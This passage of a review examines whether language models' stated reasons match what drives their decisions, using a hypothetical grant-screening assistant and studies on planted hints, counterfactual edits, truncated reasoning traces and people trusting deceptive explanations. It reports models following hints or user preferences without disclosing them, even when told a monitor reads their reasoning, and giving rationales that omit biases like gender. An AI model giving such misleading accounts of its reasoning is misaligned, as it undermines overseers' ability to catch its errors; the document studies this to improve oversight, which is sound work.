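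The loss may be smaller than it looks. Showing the reasoning made people slightly more accurate in the first half, when following the AI was a good strategy, so they had less room to improve in the second. Agreement is also an incomplete measure because it includes both accepting the AI's good advice and giving in to its mistakes. Still, people who knew that the AI could not have taken personality into account agreed with it more often after seeing its reasoning.

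An officer who reviews the foundation's refusals could be in the same position. If she has met the grant applicant and thinks highly of her, she has information the assistant lacks. A well-written rationale about the equipment limit could make her more likely to approve the refusal, which would weaken the review the foundation relies on to catch the assistant's mistakes.

### Flawed reasoning for a welcome verdict

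People may also trust reasoning because they like its conclusion. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Critical or Compliant?* with moral questions, on which most readers have their own opinions. Each of 800 people saw a picture and a short description of a situation, along with an AI's verdict on whether it was morally acceptable and the AI's reasoning. Some of the reasoning was sound, and the researchers had planted an error in the rest. Participants said whether they saw an error, how much they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

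| Reasoning | Reported an error | Agreement (1 to 7) | Trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Leaves out an important step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradicts itself | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Includes an invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Agreement with the verdict correlated strongly with trust (.82), and Park and colleagues conclude that people often judge a system by its verdict even when its reasoning is flawed. But the high correlation is not surprising, because the two questions are very similar and people answered one straight after the other. The researchers also did not vary agreement independently of the participants' own views. People also took the reasoning into account, since contradictions and invented details lowered trust by about a point.

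People who overlooked a planted error reported an average trust of 3.12, almost as high as people who had read sound reasoning. Those who noticed an error reported an average of 1.99. Missing steps were the hardest errors to spot, and Park and colleagues found they were also the most common in the reasoning of six models. To notice a missing step, a reader has to work out what should have been there, which is harder than comparing two sentences to find a contradiction.

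Confident wording reduced the share of people who reported an error, from 50.4 per cent when the reasoning contained words such as "might" to 40.5 per cent when it contained phrases such as "without doubt". Average trust barely changed, at 2.56 and 2.70, so this is another effect that would not have shown up in trust ratings.

### Explanations for false verdicts

An explanation can also support a false claim. In Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues' *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (2025), 589 people rated news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). They then saw an AI's sometimes incorrect verdict on each headline and could revise their ratings. Some saw only the verdict, such as "This is false", while others also read a reason for it written by GPT-3.

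A wrong verdict with no reason raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72. The explanations made a wrong verdict more damaging, but the verdict alone accounted for most of the change in belief.

Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. This may be because ratings had more room to move in the wrong direction, rather than because falsehoods come with better arguments. If someone already rates a true headline at 4, an honest explanation can raise the rating by only one point, while a deceptive one can lower it by three.

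The content of an explanation still had some influence. Danry and colleagues checked whether each deceptive explanation would logically support its verdict if its statements were true. People believed false headlines 0.35 points less when the explanation failed this test than when it passed. For true headlines, the logic made no reliable difference. Like the people Folkes studied at a photocopier, these readers paid some attention to the reason they were given, but false statements could still mislead them when the argument was valid.

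People were slightly more likely to believe a false headline with a deceptive explanation if they considered themselves knowledgeable about its topic. Those who did well on a test of resisting intuitive but wrong answers were not reliably harder to mislead.

### Sources and contradictions

Kim and colleagues compared explanations with outside sources that readers could check. Theta's replies contained an explanation, three links to sources, both, or neither. Half of its answers were wrong.

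| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 |

The first two gaps are negative because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so Theta's wrong answers often sounded more plausible than its right ones. Explanations alone made people accept more right answers and more wrong ones. Acceptance rose more for right answers, as in Palod and colleagues' experiment, but Kim and colleagues did not find that difference reliable.

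Sources alone raised acceptance of right answers by 6 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10. Adding an explanation to the sources made people more likely to accept right answers, but it also raised acceptance of wrong answers almost to the level seen with neither sources nor an explanation.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a link to a source. When Theta was wrong, people reached the right answer 37 per cent of the time if they opened a source, compared with 24 per cent if they had sources but didn't open any. The people who clicked may have been more careful in general, so opening the sources may not explain the whole difference.

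Some people also wrote that the mere presence of source links made an answer more believable, and 29 said they had rejected answers that had none. The sources in this experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Invented or irrelevant sources might have reassured people who never clicked just as well, without helping those who did.

Some explanations contained evidence against their own answers. In one reply, the assistant claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million, which makes the share about half. People accepted 69.7 per cent of wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, compared with 83.3 per cent of those with consistent explanations. But only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions, and the researchers did not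 put them there deliberately, so those three questions may have differed in other ways.

### Which rationales help

The best evidence is that genuine sources help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Two-sided explanations are promising because, like sources, they give readers something that could count against the answer, but the evidence for them comes from one small experiment. Reasoning traces did equally well in that experiment, but Chen, Gao and Liang found that displayed reasoning increased agreement even when people had good reason to rely on their own information.

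One-sided explanations mostly persuade people. In both experiments that compared right and wrong answers, they increased acceptance of both. The gap in acceptance between right and wrong answers widened each time, but never by a reliable amount, so it is still unclear whether the explanations also help people tell the two apart. The clearest cases of explanations that persuaded people without helping them do this are Hunsicker and colleagues' charts, which had an effect only when the scores were wrong, and the deceptive explanations GPT-3 wrote to support false verdicts.

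Persuasion can nevertheless improve people's judgements if the AI is usually right. In the experiments by Palod and by Kim and their colleagues, half of the answers were wrong, which is far worse than a good assistant would do on most questions. If an AI is right in a share *a* of cases, the share of answers that people judge correctly is

aC + (1 − a)(1 − W).

If *a*, the AI's accuracy, were 90 per cent and people accepted right and wrong answers at the rates Palod and colleagues measured, they would judge 59 per cent of answers correctly with no explanation, 66 per cent with a two-sided explanation, 71 per cent with a one-sided explanation and 72 per cent with the trace. The one-sided explanation now leads to more correct judgements than the two-sided one because many more of the answers are right. Real users would probably accept more answers from a more accurate AI, and someone who accepted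 every answer would judge 90 per cent of them correctly.

Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure for an organisation that employs people to catch an AI's occasional mistakes. If the foundation's assistant is right about 90 per cent of applications, an officer who approves every decision will also be right about 90 per cent of them, but will catch none of the mistakes. The foundation would learn more from W, the share of the assistant's wrong decisions that she approves. It could measure W by mixing decisions it knows to be wrong into her workload, some with the assistant's reasons and some without.

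## Tests that change the input and watch the decision

An officer at the foundation who can run the assistant can use counterfactual edits to test the reason given in a refusal letter. If the equipment limit drove the refusal, lowering the equipment share should make the assistant more likely to accept. If changing only the university's name has that effect, the letter left out a factor that affected the decision.

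*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of such an omission. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 100 times whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified to be a nurse, and included a line about each candidate's character and skills. It picked the woman 74 per cent of the time. Its explanations often cited age, traits or skills, but never gender. The researchers then swapped the genders and changed nothing else. GPT-3.5 picked the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70 per cent of the time, and one of its explanations credited her age and experience.

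### Reading the result of an edit

Most edits are harder to interpret. A language model can give different answers to the same input, and *From Plausible to Actionable* warns against judging faithfulness from single runs. Suppose the assistant accepts the original application in 10 per cent of runs. If the officer runs it once before an edit and once after, she will see a refusal turn into an acceptance 9 per cent of the time even if the edit does nothing. If the edit raises acceptance to 40 per cent, she will see a refusal turn into an acceptance only 36 per cent of the time.

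She therefore needs many runs of each version. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) used 30. In one case, the model Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the range of a short computer function in 26 of 30 responses. The function had inputs named "max" and "min", although "max" was not the largest number it could return. When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30 responses.

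Even many runs can miss a real cause if the assistant has a backup reason for refusing, such as a short publication list. The acceptance rates might then look like this:

| | Publication list as submitted | Longer publication list |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment at 34% of the budget | 2% | 3% |
| Equipment at 18% of the budget | 4% | 81% |

Changing only the equipment barely affects the result, so the officer would have to change both the equipment and the limit to discover that the limit mattered. With five possible reasons, there are already 32 combinations to try.

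An edit can also change more than the tester intends. To lower the equipment share, the officer has to move money to another budget line or reduce the total, and either might make the application more attractive. The new budget may also contradict the covering note, which still asks for sensors. A control edit helps, such as moving the same sum between two lines that the rules don't restrict. Karvonen and colleagues filtered out edits that changed several things at once. They also filtered out behaviour so unstable that minor rewording changed it for no apparent reason, as when a story's heroine went from "Sarah" to "Anna".

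The explanation must also be about a decision the model actually made. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) describes an experiment that fixed the answer in advance and asked a model to explain it. When the model had originally chosen a different answer, it was justifying one it had rejected. The foundation would create the same situation if one program screened applications and another wrote the letters. Editing an application could then show what influenced the first program, but the second would be explaining a decision it hadn't made.

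### Planted hints

Instead of guessing which factors matter, testers can add one to the input themselves. Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this method for step-by-step explanations in 2023. They added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, and found that models often followed them while giving other reasons in their explanations. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues applied the method to reasoning models, which write a long trace before answering. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports their finding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answers 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that non-reasoning models, an older kind, did worse and rarely mentioned the cues.

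Young extended the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint and then again with each of six hints pointing to a wrong answer. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to the hinted answer, and then had another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judge whether the reasoning trace acknowledged relying on the hint. The table leaves out the sixth hint, which only reordered the choices.

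| Hint | Influenced answers | Admitted in the trace |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question lists this answer as correct | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% |

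Overall, the traces contained acknowledgements of 69.7 per cent of the influential hints, ranging from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Acknowledgement rates were lowest when the hint was an expert's opinion or the model's own supposed earlier answer. These two hints are also the closest to ordinary conversation, where a user might mention what her doctor thinks or what the assistant told her last week.

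The rates depend heavily on what counts as an admission. Young used a second method that first searched for telltale words and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of models. This method put the overall rate at 82.6 per cent and the rate for the professor hint at 97.3 per cent. A trace that mentions the professor and then argues for the answer on other grounds passes the word search, but can fail a test of whether the reasoning depended on the hint. Differing definitions also make studies hard to compare. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent in Young's study, almost twice its earlier result, which Young attributes to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible changes to the model.

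Some of the apparent failures may not be failures, because Young ran each version once and some models may have switched to the suggested answer for reasons unrelated to the hint. Reordering the choices, without suggesting an answer in words, still produced 186 switches to the target answer. If 186 of the 650 switches after the "previous answer" hint were also unrelated to it, the models had no influence from the hint to acknowledge in more than a quarter of those cases. This estimate is rough, because some models may favor an answer because it comes first.

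Users who read only the final answer learn much less. A simple word search found references to the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the traces, compared with 28.6 per cent of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young thinks the models suppress the admission. Brevity could also explain much of the gap, since final answers are usually far shorter than traces and the prompt asked only for a choice. In either case, a letter based on the final answer would leave out the hint.

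A more recent experiment is closer to how an assistant might use personal circumstances. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models questions such as how to vote on resettling Afghan refugees, along with evidence of the user's leanings. The evidence was either a plain summary or raw material like emails, and it appeared either in the user's message or in the output of a software tool the model had supposedly called.

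Gema and colleagues distinguished mentioning a preference from recording a decision to act on it. A trace can note that the user is a conservative and then argue for the conservative side without ever stating that it is adapting the answer. They calculated how often this happens as

unrecorded adaptation = (share of answers that follow the preference) × (1 − share of those whose trace records the decision).

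If half of the answers follow the preference and 60 per cent of those record the decision, the other 40 per cent are unrecorded adaptation, which makes up 20 per cent of all answers. In all 15 models, traces recorded the decision less often when the preference came through a tool or the model had to infer it than when it came in the user's message. Unrecorded adaptation was 3 to 21 percentage points higher when the preference came through a tool. Warning the models that a monitor would read their reasoning did not reliably close the gap.

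An assistant that opens the grant applicant's covering note as an attached file would be in the tool condition, so it might use her note without mentioning it. Some of these "adapted" answers may be coincidences, though. Between 43 and 58 per cent of answers followed the user's preference, depending on the condition. The researchers counted only questions on which the model took no firm position without the cue, but each question had two sides, so a model that takes a side on a second attempt will sometimes pick the user's by chance.

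### Measuring how much each factor mattered

A planted hint tests one factor that the tester has chosen. Matton and colleagues instead test all the main facts, or "concepts", in a question. They compare how much each concept affects the answer with how often the explanations cite it as a reason. A second model finds the concepts and rewrites the question, changing or removing one concept at a time. The researchers then collect 50 answers to each version.

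They measure a concept's causal effect by how far the spread of answers moves, using a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a decision with two outcomes, let q be the acceptance rate for the original application and p the rate after an edit. The effect is then

effect = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The effect is zero if the rate stays the same and grows as the two rates move apart. If a concept can be edited in several ways, the method averages the effects of those edits. A concept's credit is the share of explanations, across the original and edited versions, that imply the concept mattered. The faithfulness score is the correlation between effect and credit.

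Suppose the foundation's assistant accepts the river survey in 10 per cent of runs. The officer might find the following:

| Edit | Acceptance after the edit | Causal effect | Letters crediting this factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment lowered to 18% | 40% | 0.31 | 95% |
| Different university | 50% | 0.51 | 0% |
| Covering note removed | 10% | 0.00 | 60% |
| Longer publication list | 20% | 0.04 | 10% |

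The correlation is −0.18, even though the letters nearly always cite the equipment limit, which does affect the decision. The letters also credit a note that has no effect and never mention the university, which has the largest effect. If they stopped crediting the note, the correlation would rise to 0.22. If 90 per cent of them also named the university, it would reach 0.93. The separate rows are more useful to the foundation than the correlation because they show which sentence to remove and which bias to fix.

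Matton and colleagues found similar patterns in real models. One question described a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale and asked which was incompetent. GPT-4o almost always answered that it could not tell. Its explanations always cited the men's actions as an influence and never their wealth, but the actions had an effect of only 0.03 on the answer, compared with 0.64 for wealth. When the researchers removed the references to wealth, GPT-4o often picked the man who had asked for help with measurements. Its reluctance to choose therefore depended on the mention of wealth, although its explanations attributed it to the question's ambiguity. Matton and colleagues link this to safety training, which teaches models to avoid judgements about social groups.

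In a medical question about a young woman who had collapsed at cheerleading practice, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's explanations always named her vital signs as an influence on its answer and never named her mental state on arrival, even though mental state had the larger effect on the answer (0.32, compared with 0.07 for vital signs). A doctor reading such an explanation would probably find nothing odd about it.

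Across 30 questions designed to reveal social bias, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. The uncertainty ranges overlap widely, and all three models are now old. GPT-3.5 scored highest, but its stated reasons left out the influence of social bias more often than GPT-4o's, which more often left out the influence of safety training. A foundation choosing by score alone could pick the model with the more harmful omissions.

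Because the method changes one concept at a time, it can miss backup reasons that would lead to the same decision. It also works less well when facts are related. If the officer deletes the flood from the covering note but the budget still lists "replacement sensors", the assistant can infer that something happened to the old ones. Matton and colleagues suggest that later versions could change several concepts at once.

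### Supplying the missing fact

Many refusals cite something the application lacks, and a direct way to test that reason is to add the missing item and ask again. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, did this with questions that offered several candidates, each with a short profile. The models picked one, then named a candidate they had ruled out and what its profile lacked.

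In one test, Llama 3.1 8B had to say which of two films had the director who died later. It chose *Nootrukku Nooru* from six options and ruled out *The Hole in the Wall*, saying that its profile "does not mention the director's death". Rastogi then added a false sentence to that profile, taken from another film's profile, stating that the director had died in 2010. Llama switched to *The Hole in the Wall* and cited the new sentence as its reason.

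The switch alone would not show that the missing date mattered, because any new sentence might have drawn the model's attention to the film. Rastogi therefore added an irrelevant sentence of similar length to the same profile, then added each of the two sentences separately to the profile of *The Subterraneans*, which the model had never mentioned. Llama kept its original choice in all three cases, and also when Rastogi repeated the question unchanged.

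This example is unusually clear. The table gives the results for all the questions. In each cell, the first number is how many questions had only the first edit make a model choose the edited option, and the second is how many had only the second edit do so. The odds ratio is one number divided by the other. The p-values are adjusted for the study's twelve comparisons.

| Comparison | Three models, four options | Three other models, four options | First three models, six options |
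|---|---|---|---|
| Missing fact v. irrelevant sentence, in the option the model had ruled out | 25 v. 7 (odds ratio 3.57, p = 0.02) | 10 v. 6 (1.67, p = 1.00) | 32 v. 15 (2.13, p = 0.15) |
| Missing fact v. irrelevant sentence, in an unmentioned option | 17 v. 6 (2.83, p = 0.24) | 13 v. 4 (3.25, p = 0.25) | 22 v. 5 (4.40, p = 0.02) |
| Irrelevant sentence in the ruled-out option v. in an unmentioned one | 19 v. 9 (2.11, p = 0.35) | 11 v. 9 (1.22, p = 1.00) | 36 v. 9 (4.00, p = 0.0008) |

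The odds ratio of 3.57 is the best evidence that the stated reasons had some influence on the choices, and the result holds when any one of the three models is left out. The effect is small in absolute terms, though. The missing fact changed the choice in 18 more questions than the irrelevant sentence did, out of about 380, or just under 5 per cent.

Rastogi designed the study mainly to detect an effect of the missing fact in the unmentioned option, with the first three models and four choices. That comparison was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Neither of the first two comparisons was significant in the three other models, although that part of the study was too small to rule out an effect of the same size. With six options, the result for the unmentioned option was significant but depended on one model, Mistral 7B.

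The strongest result came from an edit unrelated to the stated reason. Adding an irrelevant sentence to the option the model had ruled out changed more choices than adding the same sentence to an unmentioned one. The ruled-out option was usually the runner-up, with about twice the probability of the unmentioned option before any edit, so a smaller increase may have been enough for the model to choose it. Rastogi could test this explanation properly in only one model, and the result was inconclusive.

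The two inserted sentences also differed in fluency. On the third of questions where that difference was smallest, the odds ratio fell from 3.57 to 2.00 and was no longer significant. A date of death is also useful in any question about who died later, so adding one could help a film even if its absence had not caused the original rejection. The positive estimates for the unmentioned options fit that explanation.

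Some of the models' complaints could be refuted without an experiment. In about 32 per cent of the specific rejections, the profile already contained the fact that the model had called missing. An applicant who receives a letter saying that her application has no data-management plan should check her own copy before anyone runs a test.

### Using an explanation to predict decisions

The tests so far require someone to decide what counts as admitting or crediting a factor. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, avoid this by testing whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's next decision. They also object that hint tests depend on models being swayed by hints, which happens less as models improve.

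The observer, which is another language model, sees a case, the first model's decision, and a second case that differs in one or two features. It predicts the decision on the second case, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If observers predict 70 per cent of decisions correctly without an explanation and 79 per cent with one, the gain is 9 of a possible 30 percentage points, or 30 per cent.

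Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases that called for decisions such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee is about to leave. They took the second case in each pair from real data, which avoids the implausible inputs that artificial edits can create. Every model's explanations helped, with gains of 11 to 37 per cent. Accuracy itself rose by 4 to 11 percentage points.

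In 5 to 15 per cent of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led all five observers to predict the model's decision wrongly. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 could let a car kill four men or make it swerve and kill four women. It let the car continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it made the car swerve and kill the men. An observer who believed the stated principle would have predicted the second decision wrongly, and an ordinary reader would have had no reason to doubt that principle.

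It is less clear that the helpful explanations reported how the models had decided. Mayne and colleagues replaced each one with an explanation by a model from another family that had made the same decision. The original explanations did better for all five families, and the researchers infer that models have some private knowledge of how they decide. But the advantage was small:

| Model family | Gain from its own explanations | Gain from another family's explanations |
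|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |

Outsiders' explanations provided 88 to 95 per cent of the benefit, so most of it came from information that any capable model could supply, such as which symptoms suggest heart disease. This supports Wang's objection that a second program, given only the case and the verdict, could often write the same explanation. A model's own explanation added only 2 to 4 points of the gain.

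Karvonen and colleagues found no such advantage in a related test. They trained two small models to predict whether an edit would change a model's behaviour, and each predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other did. This doesn't directly contradict Mayne and colleagues, because the test asked for a yes or no answer about a proposed edit rather than a written explanation, and it could easily have missed an effect as small as theirs.

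The kind of explanation also matters. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) had three small models answer questions about a passage, then had GPT-5 mini predict the models' answers to another question about the same passage. They compared explanations the models wrote themselves with explanations built from a separate analysis of which parts of the passage had influenced the answer.

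| Explanation | Improvement in exact predictions, in points |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning written before the answer | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| Quotation of the most influential sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Explanation written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Fluent rewording of the influential evidence | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Quotation of the most influential word or phrase | −1.1 to 0.6 |

The foundation's letters are explanations written after the answer, a kind that helped little here. That looks worse than the result of Mayne and colleagues, but the second question was often unrelated to the first, so a reason for the first answer had little bearing on it. A reason like "equipment exceeds the limit" applies much more readily to a similar application with a smaller budget. The result of the prediction test therefore depends on which new cases the tester picks.

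Fluent wording did not help readers predict a model's answers, and they did far better with a quotation of the influential sentence than with a reworded explanation based on the same analysis. Step-by-step reasoning helped most, though much of its value again came from general information about the passage. For example, Llama 3 8B's reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points and of the other models' answers by an average of 18.2 points.

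A model can also write the edit itself. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026), ten models classified a text, changed as little of it as possible to reverse their own verdict, and then classified the new version. The success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. The applicant could use a version of this test by asking which change would get her accepted, if the foundation let her resubmit.

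A model can succeed at this without much self-knowledge. One of the tasks was to judge whether a film review was positive, and changing "wonderful" to "dreadful" would reverse almost any competent reader's verdict. When the models were asked to identify the reasons for their verdict before making the edit, their changes became more plausible, overlapping more with the words that people had marked as important. But the changes were also less faithful, because they reversed the verdict less often.

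These experiments support limited trust in a model's stated reasons. An explanation of a rule-like decision often improves predictions about similar cases, but usually because it describes sensible grounds for such a decision. Explanations are least reliable when a model departs from those grounds, as GPT-5.2 did when the genders changed, which is when the foundation would most need them. The observers were themselves language models, so the gains may not carry over to people.

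### Removing what the assistant claims to have considered

The same method can test an acknowledgement. If the foundation claims in its letter that the assistant considered the flood, the officer can remove the mention of the flood from the covering note and compare the scores.

Simply deleting the passage would also make the note shorter and less emotional. Following Rastogi's design, she could replace it with something irrelevant of the same length, and then with an unrelated misfortune. Suppose the cutoff is 70 out of 100, and she averages many runs for each of three possible assistants:

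| Covering note | Assistant A | Assistant B | Assistant C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The flood destroyed her sensors | 61 | 55 | 61 |
| A description of the river, of equal length | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| Thieves stole her car | 55 | 55 | 61 |

All three assistants refuse her and could send the same letter. Assistant A gave weight to the loss of the sensors, so the note had uptake, while Assistant B gave the loss no weight. Assistant C counts any hardship in her favor, which is a kind of uptake, but the letter would mislead her if it implied that the assistant had understood why she needed the equipment.

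Assistant B's result does not quite prove that the letter was false, because a conscientious official can consider a plea and conclude that the rules leave no room for it. To find out whether the assistant can respond to the note at all, the officer should run the test in a case where the note ought to matter, for example by adding a rule that exempts equipment lost in natural disasters. When she removes the mention of the flood, she should also remove other traces of it, such as the "replacement sensors" in the budget. If the decision still doesn't change, the claim that the assistant considered the flood is very hard to defend.

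To test an assistant that gives advice, the tester has to compare the advice and ignore the acknowledgement. Suppose a user asks how to prepare for an exam and mentions that she cares for her sick mother. If the tester removes that detail, the opening sympathy will disappear from the reply, but that shows only that the assistant repeated what she had written. If the study plan has the same long evening sessions with or without the detail, her circumstances affected the sympathy but not the advice.

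A plan might change even if the question doesn't, because assistants rarely write the same reply twice. The tester can allow for this by generating many plans with and without the detail, deleting the sympathetic sentences, and asking a judge which version of the question produced each plan. If the judge does no better than chance, the detail had no effect that the judge could detect.

An assistant can also use a circumstance without acknowledging it, as Gema and colleagues' models did with users' politics. The officer should therefore test applications whether or not their letters mention the note. Over a large sample, this would show her whether letters mention the note more often when it affected the score. This need not be expensive. Karvonen and colleagues spent about one or two dollars on each full investigation of 5 to 15 different edits.

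## Tests that alter the reasoning or look inside the model

The officer can edit applications and find that the university's name affects the assistant's decisions, even though its letters never mention it. The edits do not show whether the name also influenced the letters. The assistant may have ignored the name while writing and built a reasonable explanation from the budget and the verdict. Or the name may have influenced the letter without appearing in it, for instance by making its criticism of the budget harsher. *What Would Falsify It?* points out that both accounts fit the same text, so reading more letters cannot settle the question.

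The difference affects the remedy. An assistant that already uses the name when it writes might learn to disclose that it does. If the name plays no part in the writing, the foundation will have to get the true reason some other way, such as from the officer's edits. To find out which is the case, researchers intervene between the input and the explanation, either by altering a reasoning trace or by changing the numbers inside the model.

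### Cutting short or corrupting a trace

If an assistant writes a trace before it decides, a tester can alter the trace and see whether the decision changes. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, proposed four versions of this test and tried them on a large model of the time with eight sets of multiple-choice questions:

- **Truncation:** they cut the trace off after each sentence and asked for an answer.
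- **Added mistakes:** they put an error into one sentence and had the model continue from there.
- **Paraphrase:** they reworded the trace, in case the model was hiding useful information in its phrasing.
- **Filler:** they replaced the trace with rows of dots, in case the model only needed more time to compute.

The model did about as well with reworded traces, so hidden codes did not explain why traces helped. Extra computing time did not explain it either, because the dots did not improve the model's accuracy.

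The effect of truncation depended heavily on the questions. The trace changed the answer more than 60 per cent of the time in algebra problems, but less than 10 per cent of the time in three sets of basic science questions. The model got 96 per cent of the easiest science questions right with or without a trace. Traces also influenced answers to logic questions fairly strongly, but raised accuracy there by only about one percentage point.

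Later experiments also found that a trace's effect on the answer depends on the difficulty of the task. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, planted an error in a trace, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. With Gemma 2 9B, the error led to a wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of cases for school mathematics, 22.3 per cent for exam questions on many subjects and 40.9 per cent for hard reasoning problems. They conclude that traces are "decorative" on easy tasks.

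A model that gets the right answer despite a planted error in its reasoning may have ignored that reasoning, or it may have spotted the error and gone back to the question. Jia and Mu tried to use another model to separate silent recoveries from explicit corrections. The grader counted between 4 and 89 per cent of the recoveries as silent, depending on its instructions. Even a silent recovery could be a correction that the model did not mention.

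The kind of error may also matter more than Jia and Mu's main analysis suggests. They attribute nearly all the variation they could explain to difficulty. But on a set of multistep arithmetic problems, changing a number or an operation led to a wrong answer in 64.5 per cent of cases, while misleading statements did so in fewer than a quarter.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They interrupted the reasoning traces at many points and asked for an answer. They also trained a *probe*, a small program that predicts the final answer from the model's internal state, and used another model to check whether the trace so far had reached an answer.

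On general-knowledge questions, the probe and the interruptions revealed the final answer long before the reader could find it in the trace. On graduate-level science questions, all three methods improved at nearly the same rate for DeepSeek-R1, but the rates were less similar for GPT-OSS. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) likewise found that answers often settle early and that much of the reasoning comes after the answer last changes.

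Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" when a model is already confident of its answer but keeps writing as if it were not. Much of this text was unnecessary, since stopping once the probe could predict the answer with high confidence shortened traces by up to 80 per cent on the general-knowledge questions, with similar accuracy. The text may still be true, just as a person who guesses an answer at once and then checks it may describe good grounds for the guess.

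In almost all traces where the model backtracked or announced a sudden realisation, the probe also detected a large change in the model's expected answer. The evidence was less consistent on whether the change happened at the same moment as the words.

### What an influential trace can leave out

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes three properties of a trace. It is *sufficient* if it determines the answer, *necessary* if changing it changes the answer, and *complete* if it captures everything in the prompt that affected the answer. Planting errors in a trace tests only whether it is necessary.

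Suppose the foundation's assistant adds up the grant applicant's budget in its trace, finds equipment at 34 per cent and refuses her. The officer changes the figure in the trace to 18 per cent and the assistant accepts her, so the trace clearly influenced the decision. But the assistant may have examined her budget so strictly because of the university's name, while overlooking the same problem in other applications. The trace would then pass the officer's test but omit the cause that the applicant would most want to know about.

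Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, found reasoning traces that influenced answers but omitted one of their causes. They gave three fairly small models hints that pointed to wrong or different answers, and at least 80 per cent of the traces behind hinted answers did not mention the hint. Replacing the traces that omitted the hint with three dots changed the answer in more than 20 per cent of cases in many settings, and in 60 per cent in one. Part of a hint's effect also passed through traces that never mentioned it.

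Zaman and Srivastava offer this as evidence that such traces are not mere afterthoughts. It is less reassuring for a reader, because a rationalisation could work in the same way. The hint biases the argument towards one answer, and the argument then produces that answer, but the reader sees only the argument.

### Asking for the reason first

To study a trace, a tester may have to ask the model for one, and the request can change the model's decision. In *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?*, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) had models answer a survey as American residents with a given political party and housing situation. The questions were about whether they would support, or vote for, affordable housing two miles or an eighth of a mile from home.

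Three of the models answered matched prompts in three formats: a choice alone, a choice followed by a short reason, and a short reason followed by a choice. The table shows how often the choice differed from the one the model made when it gave no reason, out of 360 comparisons per format.

| Model | Reason after the choice | Reason before the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.6% | 20.6% |
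| Phi-4 14B | 20.6% | 29.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.4% | 35.3% |

A reason that comes after the choice cannot have influenced it, so the middle column mostly shows how much answers vary between runs. Giving the reason first changed more choices than that, by about 17 in every 100 for Qwen, 34 for Gemma and 9 for Phi. Qwen and Gemma also became less supportive of the housing on average, while Phi's changes in each direction nearly cancelled out.

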